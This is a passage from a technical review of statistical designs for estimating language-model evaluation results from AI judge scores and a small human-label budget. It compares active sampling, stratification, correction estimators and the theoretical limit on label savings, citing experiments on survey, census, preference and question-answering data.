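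Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of one half of the pool and 25% of the other. Compared with uniform sampling, the square-root rule reduces the variance by a factor of 1.44, while sampling in proportion to the score itself doesn't reduce it. Mixing the score equally with uniform sampling raises the factor to 1.37. An evaluator with yes/no verdicts should therefore take the square root first, then mix in some uniform sampling as protection.

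### Updating the rule as labels arrive

The sequential version goes through the pool one item at a time. At each step, the current model predicts the label and sets the probability that a person labels the item, and a coin flip with that probability determines whether one does. After every batch of new labels, the evaluator retrains the model, which changes its predictions and uncertainty scores for later items. The estimate stays unbiased because each item's prediction and labeling probability depend only on earlier items, so both are fixed before the coin is flipped.

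The procedure spreads the budget over the pool by setting a target of tn/N labels by step t. It caps each labeling probability at that target minus the number of labels collected so far. Much of the budget would go unused if the model's uncertainty stayed low, so at regular intervals the procedure ignores the uncertainty score and sets the probability to the cap. The usual confidence interval is valid at the end of the run if the model and the sampling rule stabilize as labels accumulate. Checking the results after every label and choosing when to stop requires a different kind of interval.

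Evaluators usually keep an AI judge fixed during an evaluation. They can still use incoming labels to improve the uncertainty score, which is often the weaker of the two inputs.

### Savings on surveys, census records and proteins

Zrnic and Candès tested the batch version on three kinds of data, none of which involved an AI judge. They used a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election to estimate the shares of people who approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging. A decision-tree model predicted each person's answer from background information such as age, education and party. They used California census data to estimate the relationship between age and income, controlling for sex. For proteins, they combined laboratory measurements with predictions from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structure, to estimate how strongly two protein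 properties are associated.

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared the number of labels that each method needed for a 90% interval of the same width.

| Target | Labels saved compared with human or laboratory labels alone | Labels saved compared with PPI and uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
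| Age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

The last column isolates the benefit of choosing which items to label. A 25% saving means PPI with uniform sampling needs 1.33 times as many labels. The census figure is higher, at over 2.5 times, but its target is a regression coefficient. Some people affect such a coefficient far more than others, and the best rule multiplies the expected error by this influence. A plain average gives every item the same influence, so the survey results are a better guide to what an evaluator of language models could gain.

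In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, Skalnes and Oberst (2026) reran these comparisons with a modified sampling method and budgets of 100 to 1,000 labels. Their intervals were 11–12% narrower than those from uniform sampling on the survey data and 41% narrower on the census data. This means they would need about 21–23% and 65% fewer labels for the same interval width, close to the original results. On the protein data, the intervals were 11% narrower but contained the true value in only 86% of runs instead of 90%, and the estimates were not significantly more accurate than under uniform sampling.

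Sampling by uncertainty can also require more labels than uniform sampling if the model is poor. Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten people and compared three procedures: active sampling with that model, active sampling with retraining after every 100 responses, and PPI with uniform sampling. Active sampling with retraining needed about 40% fewer labels for Biden and 45% fewer for Trump than active sampling without it, but only 30% and 35% fewer than PPI. Active sampling without retraining therefore needed around 17% more labels than PPI with uniform sampling.

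The 30% and 35% savings come partly from a difference in the models. The winning procedure's model improved throughout, while the uniform baseline kept the model trained on ten people. A fairer test would have retrained the baseline's model on the uniformly sampled labels too.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label online requests for politeness, headlines for their stance on global warming, and news articles for political leaning. After each label, they asked the model for the probability that the label was correct.

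As human labels came in, they trained a small model to predict GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence, updating it after every 50 or 100 items. They set each item's probability of being labeled in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error, as the best rule requires. The stated probabilities did not need to be accurate. They only had to separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones, because the model learned the size of the errors from the human labels. In all three settings, GPT-4o was more accurate when it reported more confidence.

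Their estimator also includes the tuned coefficient λ from PPI++. The table converts their results with 500 human labels into label savings factors.

| Target | Sampling by confidence, tuned λ | Uniform sampling, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 4.19 | 0.92 |
| Link between affirming words and stance | 2.03 | 1.14 |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 1.30 | 1.21 |
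| Share of right-leaning articles | 1.64 | 1.61 |

The two columns differ in both the sampling and the choice of λ. The values below 1 show that giving GPT-4o full weight made the estimate worse than using human labels alone. Tuning λ would have corrected most of that without changing which items people labeled, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from selective labeling.

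The last two rows matter most for model evaluation because they are the only plain averages. In those rows, selective labeling and a tuned λ together improved on the simpler method by 8% and 2%. The factor of 4.19 is for a regression coefficient.

Tuning λ protects the estimate from bad AI annotations but not from bad labeling probabilities, because each human label has a weight of 1/πᵢ even at λ = 0. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate confidence scores can therefore make the estimate worse than a plain average of human labels on uniformly sampled items.

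*Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to U-statistics, which are averages over pairs or larger groups of items, and derives the best sampling rule for them. Rules also exist for raters who charge different prices.

### Active testing

Machine learning researchers had already developed a similar method under another name. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) estimates a model's average loss on a test set, such as its error rate, from a small number of labels, without using judge scores. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts the loss on each unlabeled item, and the procedure picks items one at a time with probability proportional to the predicted loss.

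The idea comes from importance sampling. If the evaluator could pick items in exact proportion to their true losses, dividing each loss by its probability would give the same number every time, and one label would reveal the average. Real predictions are imperfect, so the evaluator needs many labels, and the sample contains too many difficult items. Kossen and colleagues correct for this with weights from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues. The result is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

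$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

Here ℓₘ is the loss on the m-th item picked, and qₘ is the probability of picking it from the N − m + 1 remaining items. Under uniform sampling qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1 and the formula is a plain average. An item that was less likely to be picked than under uniform sampling gets a weight above 1. The weights also approach 1 as n approaches N, because labeling the whole pool leaves no sampling bias to correct.

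Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, published in July 2026, add the missing judge. A separate model predicts the label of every item, and these predictions imply a predicted loss ℓ̃ᵢ for each item and an average predicted loss R̃ over the pool. The method applies the LURE weights to

$$\ell_i - \lambda\,(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)$$

instead of ℓᵢ. The term in brackets averages zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. At λ = 0 it is LURE.

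The correction changes which items are worth labeling. LURE favors items with a large expected loss, even if the judge could predict that loss perfectly. The new rule favors items whose corrected quantity is likely to be large, whether positive or negative. It measures that size by the square root of the quantity's expected square, as in the square-root rule.

The rule gives some chance of selection to items that the judge gets right. Suppose the loss is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, λ is 1, and the judge predicts an average loss of 0.2. The corrected quantity is then 0.2 for any item the judge gets right, 1.2 for a bad answer it passes, and −0.8 for a good answer it fails. Bad answers that the judge passes should therefore have the highest chance of selection, but items it gets right keep a moderate chance. In active statistical inference, those items would ideally have no chance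 of selection, because that method adds the judge's average outside the weighted part of its formula.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets and two image-classification datasets, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 runs each. Strong general-purpose models for tables and images supplied the extra predictions. The method usually had a lower median squared error than random sampling, LURE and an earlier method that fills in predicted losses for the whole pool. That earlier method sometimes did better with very few labels, but it is biased.

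On the image data, LURE did worse than random sampling, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The new method was less sensitive to this problem, although with λ = 1 it did only as well as random sampling on one of the two image datasets. The paper does not test an AI judge grading text, but it cites 2025 work by Berrada and colleagues that applied LURE to evaluating large language models.

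### Keeping to the label budget

Active statistical inference flips an independent coin for each item, so it fixes only the expected number of labels, whereas LURE always uses exactly n. With 10,000 items and a uniform labeling probability of 0.05, the expected number is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22, so roughly half of all runs will go over 500. When Liu and colleagues adapted a robust variant of active statistical inference to their question-answering pools, it exceeded its nominal budget of 250 labels in about 48% of runs. They also tested a capped version of the standard method that never exceeds the budget.

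A 4% overrun may be tolerable when an evaluator pays by the label, but less so when a fixed group of experts has a fixed number of hours. Stopping when the budget runs out would prevent the overrun, but it changes the labeling probabilities that the estimator divides by.

The varying count also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the judge scores every item exactly 10 points too high. With uniform sampling and a fixed number of labels, PPI measures this error exactly. With independent coin flips, the formula divides the total error by the expected number of labels, 500, rather than the actual number. If people label 522 items, it subtracts 10.44 points instead of 10.

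Skalnes and Oberst keep the same estimator but remove both problems with conditional Poisson sampling, which survey statisticians have studied since the 1960s. In principle, the evaluator flips all the coins again and again until exactly n items come up heads. Discarding the other samples shifts each item's chance of selection, so an iterative calculation first adjusts the coins to give every item its intended labeling probability in the samples that are kept. The software then draws such a sample directly, without discarding any.

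They prove that in large samples the variance is never higher than with independent coin flips, whatever the labeling probabilities. When people label only a small part of the pool, the reduction is approximately b²/n, where b is the judge's average error. In the first section's example, where the judge was 5 points too generous, the reduction is 0.0025/n out of about 0.13/n, or 2%. Variation in the number of labels therefore has little effect on precision unless the judge is badly biased.

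The experiments support this. In a simulation where the predictor's bias was as large as the standard deviation of its errors, fixing the count lowered the root mean squared error by 30%. On the survey, census and protein data from Zrnic and Candès, the two sampling methods were within 2% of each other. Skalnes and Oberst also trained an income model on California data and used it in four other states, where it overestimated average income by 8–29%. Fixing the count lowered the error by 3–4% in the two states with the largest bias and made no significant difference in the other two.

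The computation is fast for most evaluations. Preparing to draw 1,000 labels took less than half a second for pools of about 6,000 items and 17 seconds for a pool of 190,000. Memory becomes the limit at much larger sizes, since choosing 10,000 items from ten million would require a table of about 800 gigabytes.

An evaluator who wants unequal labeling probabilities therefore has little reason to accept an unpredictable number of labels. But fixing the number of labels does not make up for bad probabilities. Skalnes and Oberst distorted the survey model so that it predicted 65% approval of Trump's messaging instead of the true 30%. When they used this model for both the sampling and the correction, the root mean squared error was 86% higher than under uniform sampling.

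## How much do these designs gain over uniform sampling and over each other?

The results so far come from tests with different baselines. Fisch and colleagues compared stratified PPI with PPI++ and with human labels alone, while Zrnic and Candès compared active sampling with PPI under uniform sampling. Neither test included the stratified human mean, which is simpler than both methods and can use the same judge scores. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a comparison of stratification, correction, uneven allocation and active sampling on the same data.

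### The replay experiment

People had already labeled every item in the four datasets.

| Dataset | Size | What one human label records | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 response pairs | share of raters, usually four, who prefer a designated response | Mistral or Qwen |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 response pairs | win, tie or loss for the response from a GPT-4 model | Mistral or Qwen |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 response pairs | win, tie or loss for a designated response | Mistral or Qwen |
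| AttributedQA | 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems | majority verdict of five raters on whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS |

The preference judges were two mid-sized open models, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each gave probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss, and the judge score is the win probability plus half the tie probability. Because judges can favor the response they read first, each judge scored every pair in both orders, and the two scores were averaged. The AttributedQA scores were published scores from AutoAIS, a model that checks whether a passage supports an answer.

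The second Chatbot Arena target is how much better GPT-4 models do against Claude models than against GPT-3.5 models. That makes four preference targets with two judges each, plus the 19 question-answering systems, for a total of 27 cases.

In each replay, a method could use all the judge scores but human labels for only a quarter of the pool, such as 162 pairs in AlpacaFarm or 250 answers from one AttributedQA system. The researchers kept existing groups separate, such as HelpSteer3's four task categories, and divided each group into ten equal strata by judge score. Their reference method was the stratified human mean with proportional allocation. The table shows how much the MSE rose or fell when they changed one part of that design or replaced it with an active method.

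| Change from the reference | MSE on the 8 preference cases | MSE on the 19 AttributedQA systems |
|---|---|---|
| No score strata | +7% to +62% | about +50% to +200% |
| Add the best possible fixed linear correction | −1.0% to −3.5% | −1.5% to −5.3% |
| Add a correction fitted once per group | +0.2% to +1.0% | −3.1% to +1.0% |
| Add a correction fitted in every stratum | +3% to +9% | −0.2% to +4% |
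| Allocate labels by judge scores | −7.1% to +3.9% | −49.5% to +71.7% |
| Use the best possible allocation | −1.0% to −11.1% | −7.8% to −69.3% |
| Use capped active statistical inference | −1% to +25% | −27% to +65% |
| Use robust active inference | +6% to +32% | −17% to +35% |

The first row shows the gain from stratifying by score. Among the changes that use only information an evaluator would have, this is the only one that made a difference in the same direction in every case. Without score strata, the MSE was up to 1.62 times the reference MSE on the preference data and up to about three times on AttributedQA.

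These ratios overstate the saving in labels, because a uniform sample also becomes more precise as it covers more of a fixed pool. With a quarter of the pool labeled, uniform sampling would need about twice as many labels to cut its MSE to a third, and 40% more to match the best preference result. When the researchers labeled only 5% of each pool, the MSE ratios were about the same, but the largest corresponded to 2.7 times as many labels.

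A better judge also improved the stratified human mean. On all four preference targets, strata built from Qwen's scores gave an MSE 8–13% lower than strata built from Mistral's. Even the best possible linear correction would reduce the MSE by less than that with either set of strata.

### Why a correction adds little after stratification

On the preference data without score strata, a fitted correction cut the MSE to between 0.62 and 0.95 times that of the human average. Stratification without any correction cut it to between 0.62 and 0.93 times. As in the earlier 80/20 illustration, the two methods remove the same part of the variance:

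$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid f)\big]}_{\text{variation among items with the same score}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f]\big)}_{\text{variation the score predicts}}.$$

Both target the second term. Neither can reduce the first, since items with the same score look identical to both methods.

Fogliato and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers. If the score equals the true expected label, correcting a uniform sample leaves exactly the first term's share of the total variance. Proportional stratification leaves nearly the same share once scores barely differ within each stratum. They therefore expected a correction to have almost no effect on a finely stratified sample, and in their experiments the corrected and uncorrected estimates were almost equally precise.

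After stratification, a linear correction can further reduce MSE by a proportion equal to a weighted average of the squared correlations between judge scores and human labels within each stratum. Liu and colleagues found reductions of 1.00–5.27% with the best fixed coefficients, which correspond to typical correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.23. An evaluator would also have to estimate the coefficients from the labels, and the resulting noise eliminated the small gain in most cases.

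A nonlinear correction might capture a relationship that a straight line misses. On the preference data, three ways of recalibrating the scores, two of them nonlinear, gave between 0.62 and 0.97 times the MSE of the human mean without score strata. With ten strata per group, the range was 0.99 to 1.03.

Correction with the judge scores remains useful if the sampling has not already used them. Fogliato and colleagues recommend it, for example, when an evaluator has inherited a uniform sample. It can also help when the strata are not score ranges. GLIDE, the software library described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), lets the user stratify by any category already recorded for the items in the pool. Strata based on topic or language leave much of the score's information unused, so correction can still reduce the error considerably.

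Fisch and colleagues reported that stratified PPI gave intervals up to 30% narrower than those from human labels alone on one AttributedQA system, which implies about half the variance. In the later experiment, the stratified human mean alone removed between a third and two thirds of the variance on systems from the same dataset. Given the overlap, much of the earlier gain may have come from the strata, with little help from the correction inside them.

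### Uneven allocation has the largest gains and losses

An uneven allocation exploits differences in how much the labels vary within strata, so it can help even when a correction cannot.

Liu and colleagues set the allocation from the judge's probabilities alone, much as stratified PPI does, and kept the stratified human mean as the estimator. This lowered the MSE on 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The largest drop was 49.5%, for RTR-2. Within each of that system's five lowest-scoring strata, all the human labels were the same, so one label per stratum would have been enough to find its average, and the other labels were more useful elsewhere. Stratification and uneven allocation together reduced the MSE for RTR-2 to 18% of its value under uniform sampling. Uniform sampling would need about 640 labels instead of 250 to match that precision.

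The worst increase was 71.7%, on a system where the judge was nearly certain about answers that people often rejected. On another system, a 51% increase cancelled the benefit of stratification and left the MSE 2% higher than with a uniform sample of the same size. The average result across AttributedQA is therefore a poor guide for a single evaluation.

Less improvement was possible on the preference data. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, even an allocation computed from the complete human labels would have lowered the MSE by only 1.0–3.3%, because the labels varied by similar amounts in every stratum. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen as the judge, however, the best allocation would have lowered the MSE by 11.1%, and the allocation based on judge scores lowered it by 7.1%.

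For estimates that also use the judge's scores, Kim compared a single sampling rate with separate rates for two strata. Separate rates saved the most when the judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in the other, especially if the well-predicted stratum was large. Suppose the judge explains 90% of the label variance in one half of a pool and 10% in the other, and a correction is fitted in each half. Moving labels to the second half then divides the estimate's variance by 1.25 compared with proportional allocation. If the well-predicted stratum makes up 80% of the pool, the factor is 1.33. A judge that explains half the variance everywhere gives no such gain, although its average quality may be just as good.

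### Why the baseline decides the verdict

Researchers usually test active methods against uniform sampling with the same estimator, which isolates the benefit of choosing items selectively. But an evaluator is choosing between an active method and anything else they could do with the same scores and budget.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* is a clear example. The method spends some labels on learning where the judge errs, then chooses a compromise between uncertainty-based sampling and uniform sampling. If π is the uncertainty-based labeling probability, its preferred rule makes the final probability proportional to

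$$\pi^{\,1-\rho}\,(\pi^{\text{unif}})^{\rho},$$

where ρ = 0 gives pure uncertainty sampling and ρ = 1 gives uniform sampling. If ρ is estimated accurately, the variance in large samples is no higher than at either end. The paper tests this on survey, census and text-annotation data, and the method was essentially never worse than uniform or standard active sampling. None of these tests included a stratified human mean.

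Liu and colleagues tested the robust method on AttributedQA at a nominal budget of 250 labels. It had a lower MSE than its own uniform control on 18 of 19 systems, by as much as 28%, but it beat the proportional stratified human mean on only four.

On the system RTR-6, the robust method's MSE was 15% below that of its uniform control but 2% above that of the stratified mean. The control's MSE was therefore about 21% higher than the stratified mean's. Dividing the reported ratios in the same way for all 19 systems gives a gap of 12% to 32%. Selective labeling closed most of that gap on many systems and all of it on four. A likely cause of the gap is that the robust method and its control both give the judge full weight, so they depend on the numerical accuracy of its scores, whereas the stratified mean uses only their order.

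GLIDE's capped version of active statistical inference, which tunes the judge's weight, beat the proportional stratified mean on seven systems. It used about 245 labels on average and the robust method used slightly more than 250, so the researchers also compared each method with a stratified mean that had the same number of labels. The capped version still won on seven systems and the robust method on four.

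The stratified mean with score-based allocation, which moves labels between the ten strata, had a lower MSE than this capped method on 16 of the 19 systems at the same nominal budget. Those 16 include six of the seven systems on which the capped method beat proportional sampling. On RTR-2, the capped method cut the MSE by 27%, and the stratified mean cut it by 49.5%. Ten different labeling rates were evidently enough to exploit the differences the judge could identify.

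The active methods helped even less on the preference data. The robust method beat the stratified mean in none of the eight cases, and the capped method beat it in one, by 1%. Selecting items unequally within the score strata did not help consistently either. With proportional allocation and the LURE weights described earlier, the MSE was 0.95 to 1.01 times that of ordinary stratified sampling on AttributedQA, and 0.99 to 1.02 times on the preference data.

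In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) also found that the gain depends on the baseline. Their method resembles sequential active inference, but it chooses the next item from everything still unlabeled instead of going through the pool in a fixed order. With the same predictor and uncertainty score, it was more efficient than sequential active inference in the vast majority of settings across eight datasets. Its advantage over PPI and uniform sampling was less consistent, and the extra adaptivity sometimes made the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the start of sampling, when the method has few labels from which to learn where the predictor errs.

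### Large gains on one task

The largest gains in the comparison by Liu and colleagues all come from AttributedQA. Its 19 systems answered the same questions and were scored by the same judge, so their results are closer to 19 variations of one test than to 19 independent tests. The task also suits an AI judge, because reading a passage and an answer is often enough to tell whether the passage supports the answer, and a majority of five raters gives a fairly stable label. Preferences between two responses are more subjective, which limits how well any judge can predict them.

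Even the preference results may somewhat overstate the gains in a new evaluation. Among the preference datasets, stratification helped most on HelpSteer3, which excludes items on which raters strongly disagreed. A new evaluation would include such items. But the judges had only 24 and 27 billion parameters, and a stronger judge could make stratification more valuable, as the difference between Mistral and Qwen suggests. A stronger judge would not necessarily make a correction more valuable after stratification, since better scores also make better strata.

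The experiment treats each pool as fixed, so it measures how well a method estimates the average over the items in that pool. It doesn't show which design will do best on a new pool, and the researchers found no rule based on scores alone that reliably predicts this. A lower MSE also doesn't guarantee valid intervals or a better choice between systems.

### The same pattern in image classification

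An older comparison covers many more tasks, but it tests image classifiers instead of language models. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of one CLIP model, which matches images with text descriptions, on 34 classification tasks. A larger CLIP model acted much like an AI judge by estimating the probability that the first model's answer was correct. They used ten strata and tested the probabilities both before and after calibration, which adjusts them to match how often the answers are right.

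The table summarizes their results by task. Each number is the MSE divided by the MSE of the plain average under uniform sampling, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Method | Raw scores: median (range) | Tasks above 1 | Calibrated scores: median (range) | Tasks above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with correction | 0.68 (0.27–1.82) | 11 | 0.61 (0.19–1.06) | 3 |
| Proportional strata, no correction | 0.61 (0.18–1.02) | 3 | 0.61 (0.19–1.05) | 3 |
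| Neyman allocation, no correction | 0.76 (0.11–1.55) | 12 | 0.54 (0.12–1.11) | 7 |

With calibrated scores, correction and proportional stratification have the same median and almost the same range, as expected from the argument about shared information. With raw scores, correction was worse than uniform sampling on about a third of the tasks, because it used a fixed weight of one and the misleading probabilities added noise. Stratification was barely affected, because calibration changes the probabilities much more than their order. The few values slightly above 1 for stratification are probably simulation noise, since proportional stratification cannot be noticeably worse than uniform sampling in a large pool.

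Neyman allocation had the best median with calibrated scores and the worst with raw ones. However, the researchers fitted the calibration on the labels of a random half of each dataset, which they did not count toward the budget, and tested the methods on the other half. An evaluator with a few hundred labels in total could not do this without suitable labels from earlier work. The raw-score results are therefore the better guide for a first evaluation, and proportional stratification was the safest of the three methods with raw scores.

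The gain varied greatly between tasks. On handwritten digits, proportional strata based on raw scores cut the MSE by 82%. On about a third of the tasks, they changed it by less than 10%, because the larger model's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### A test on language-model benchmarks

A separate team working with language models also found that strata did better than individually weighted items. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the accuracy of Qwen and GPT-5.4 models on four benchmarks, three with text questions and one with both text and images. The benchmarks' answer keys stood in for human labels. A smaller model answered each question ten times, and the team used the variation in meaning among its answers, called semantic entropy, in place of a judge's scores.

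They put the questions on which the smaller model always gave the same answer into one stratum and divided the rest into four more by semantic entropy. To set the allocation, they calculated the average share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one in each stratum, written p_h, and used

$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right).$$

The constant 0.75 keeps the design close to proportional allocation. The square root lies between 0 and 0.5, so a question in the most heavily sampled stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be labeled as one in the least sampled, apart from rounding. This limit reduces the possible gain when the smaller model's uncertainty is accurate, but it prevents the severe undersampling that caused the worst AttributedQA results.

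With 70 labels, the MSE was up to 28% lower than under uniform sampling. On average across the experiments, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. The researchers also tried selecting individual questions by either next-word uncertainty or semantic entropy and applying LURE weights, but neither measure beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to questions that were easy for the smaller model but that the larger one got wrong. These questions had a low chance of selection, so the few that were selected received very large weights. In a stratified sample, all labeled questions in a stratum have the same weight, so one such question moves the estimate much less.

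## Can selective labeling more than double the value of a human label when the judge is weak?

Developers often need human labels most when a model is new, and a new model may be better than any judge they could use to grade it. For this situation, Dorner and colleagues proved that adding judge scores to human labels can at most double the value of each label. Their proof assumes uniform sampling, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who uses the judge's scores to decide which items people label. In theory, that evaluator can increase the value of each label by far more than a factor of two.

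### Where the factor of two comes from

The theorem covers yes/no labels and yes/no verdicts. It applies when the judge agrees with people on at least half of the items, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. A judge that approved every answer would agree with people exactly as often as the model is right, so a weak judge, as the theorem defines it, does no better than that. It can still be informative because it makes mistakes on different items than a judge that approved everything.

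The proof has two steps. The first shows that the correlation ρ between verdicts and labels determines the largest possible gain. Under uniform sampling, the evaluator has n items with both a verdict and a label, and many more with only a verdict. Three unknown numbers describe these data: the share θ of good answers, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the share of bad answers that it fails. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, equals the variance of PPI++ with the best λ in this setting. So no unbiased estimate can have a label savings factor above 1/(1 − ρ²), however many items the judge scores.

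The second step shows that a weak judge has a squared correlation of at most one half. For each combination of model score and agreement rate, Dorner and colleagues look for the most useful judge. It turns out to be one that never passes a bad answer and agrees with people as often as the condition allows, which is on a share θ of items. For this judge,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{2\theta - 1}{2\theta}, \qquad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} = 2\theta .$$

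Suppose the model is right on 90 of 100 questions. A judge with 90% agreement makes ten mistakes. In the best case, it fails all ten bad answers and also fails ten good ones. Every answer it passes is then good, but half of the answers it fails are also good. The squared correlation is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. A better model gives fewer bad answers, but a weak judge can still make as many mistakes as there are bad answers. The factor approaches 2 only as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. For a model that is right 70% of the time, it is at most 1.4.

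Many weak judges do much worse than this. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge answers it too and passes the model's answer if the two match. If the model is right whenever the judge is right, then the judge is wrong whenever the model is wrong. Since there is only one wrong answer to each question, the two match and the judge passes every wrong answer. Dorner and colleagues show that the factor in this case is at most 1.125.

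*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, the level at which effective sample size rose by about 50% in its simulations. By the formula above, a weak judge can reach 0.4 only if the model is right at least 83% of the time.

### Probability scores and stronger judges

A judge that reports a probability gives more information than one that only passes or fails an answer. Dorner and colleagues extend the ceiling to such judges with a measure called soft agreement. If the judge gives an answer a probability s, its soft agreement is s if people approve the answer and 1 − s if they reject it.

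If the probabilities are accurate, soft agreement on items scored s averages s² + (1 − s)², or 1 − 2s(1 − s). The term s(1 − s) is the variance of the human label on those items. When overall soft agreement is at most θ, this variance must therefore average at least (1 − θ)/2. A correction cannot remove it, so the factor is at most

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{(1-\theta)/2} = 2\theta,$$

the same limit as for verdicts. Inaccurate probabilities don't help the judge escape, because replacing them with accurate ones never lowers the correlation.

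For probability scores, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for the PPI++ estimator. *MEC* (2026), a paper on estimating averages from partly labeled data, gives a more general bound for large samples. With uniform sampling, the labels contribute at least E[σ²(x)]/n to the variance of any regular estimator, a class that includes the standard ones. Here x is what the evaluator knows about an item before labeling it, and σ²(x) is the variance of human labels among items with the same x. If x is the judge's score, the weak-judge condition again gives a limit of 2θ.

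The maximum gain rises as the judge improves. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the maximum is a factor of 2/ε, so a judge with half the model's error rate could in principle give a factor of 4. Actual gains can be much smaller. The judge at the start of the first section was wrong on 12.5% of items, half the model's error rate, but its squared correlation was 0.42 and its factor was only 1.7.

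Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge is better than chance, its squared correlation with human labels cannot exceed the share of good answers it passes or the share of bad answers it fails, whichever is lower. A judge that fails only 30% of bad answers therefore gives a factor of at most 1.43, even if it agrees with people on nearly every answer.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem holds under five conditions:

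- People label a uniform random sample. The judge's scores have no influence on which items they see.
- The judge is a black box. The estimator uses its verdicts and the human labels, but not the prompts, topics or answer lengths, which might help predict where the judge errs.
- The estimate is unbiased. A method that accepts some bias, for example by leaning on results from earlier models, might have a lower mean squared error.
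- Labels and verdicts are yes or no. The version for probability scores covers fewer estimators.
- The judge agrees with people no more often than the model is right. This may not hold if checking an answer is easier than producing one, or if the developer has enough data to train a specialized judge.

The last condition concerns agreement about the model's answers, which can differ from the judge's accuracy on the task. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the judge and the model can both choose wrong but different options. The judge then correctly marks the model's answer wrong without knowing the right one. Its agreement rate can therefore be higher than its accuracy, so a judge that answers questions less accurately than the model may not be weak in the theorem's sense.

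Dorner and colleagues checked the ceiling on models from 2024 by calculating 1/(1 − ρ²) from complete labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the factor was below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often far below 2, even when the judge was stronger than the model. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot responses and GPT-4 was the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On the question-answering benchmark TruthfulQA, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

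The researchers also replaced the verdicts of one judge, Llama 3.1 405B, with its probabilities for the four answer options. This raised the factor for every model they tested on MMLU. It stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5 but slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. The ceiling therefore seems a reasonable guide for models near the judge's level, provided sampling is uniform.

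### How selection removes the ceiling

Selective labeling changes what limits precision. Suppose the evaluator treats all items with the same judge report x as one stratum and divides the labels by Neyman's rule. In a large pool, the variance is then (E[σ(x)])²/n, where σ(x) is the standard deviation of human labels within a stratum and E averages over the pool. Writing Y for the human label, as before, the label savings factor is

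$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{\left(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(x)]\right)^2} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)]}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(x)]\right)^2}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the best that uniform sampling can do, and it is at most 2θ for a weak judge. The second is the gain from moving labels to less predictable items, and it has no fixed upper limit.

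In the example with 100 questions, the judge passes 80% of the answers, all of them good, and fails the other 20%, half of them good. People's labels vary only among the failed answers, so an evaluator who somehow knew this would label only those. The average standard deviation within the two groups is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the variance of all the labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the factor is 0.09/0.1² = 9. Under uniform sampling, the same judge gives a factor of at most 1.8.

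The gap widens if the judge is uncertain about fewer items. In each row of the table, people approve everything the judge is sure about and half of the rest. The judge's agreement rate equals the model's score, so the judge always meets the weak-judge condition.

| Share of items the judge is unsure about | Model's score | Highest factor with uniform sampling | Factor with ideal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
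| 40% | 80% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 20% | 90% | 1.8 | 9 |
| 10% | 95% | 1.9 | 19 |
| 2% | 99% | 1.98 | 99 |

A judge that is weak overall can therefore still be very useful for choosing which items people label, as long as it identifies a large group of items on which the human label is certain.

### How quickly hidden errors use up the gain

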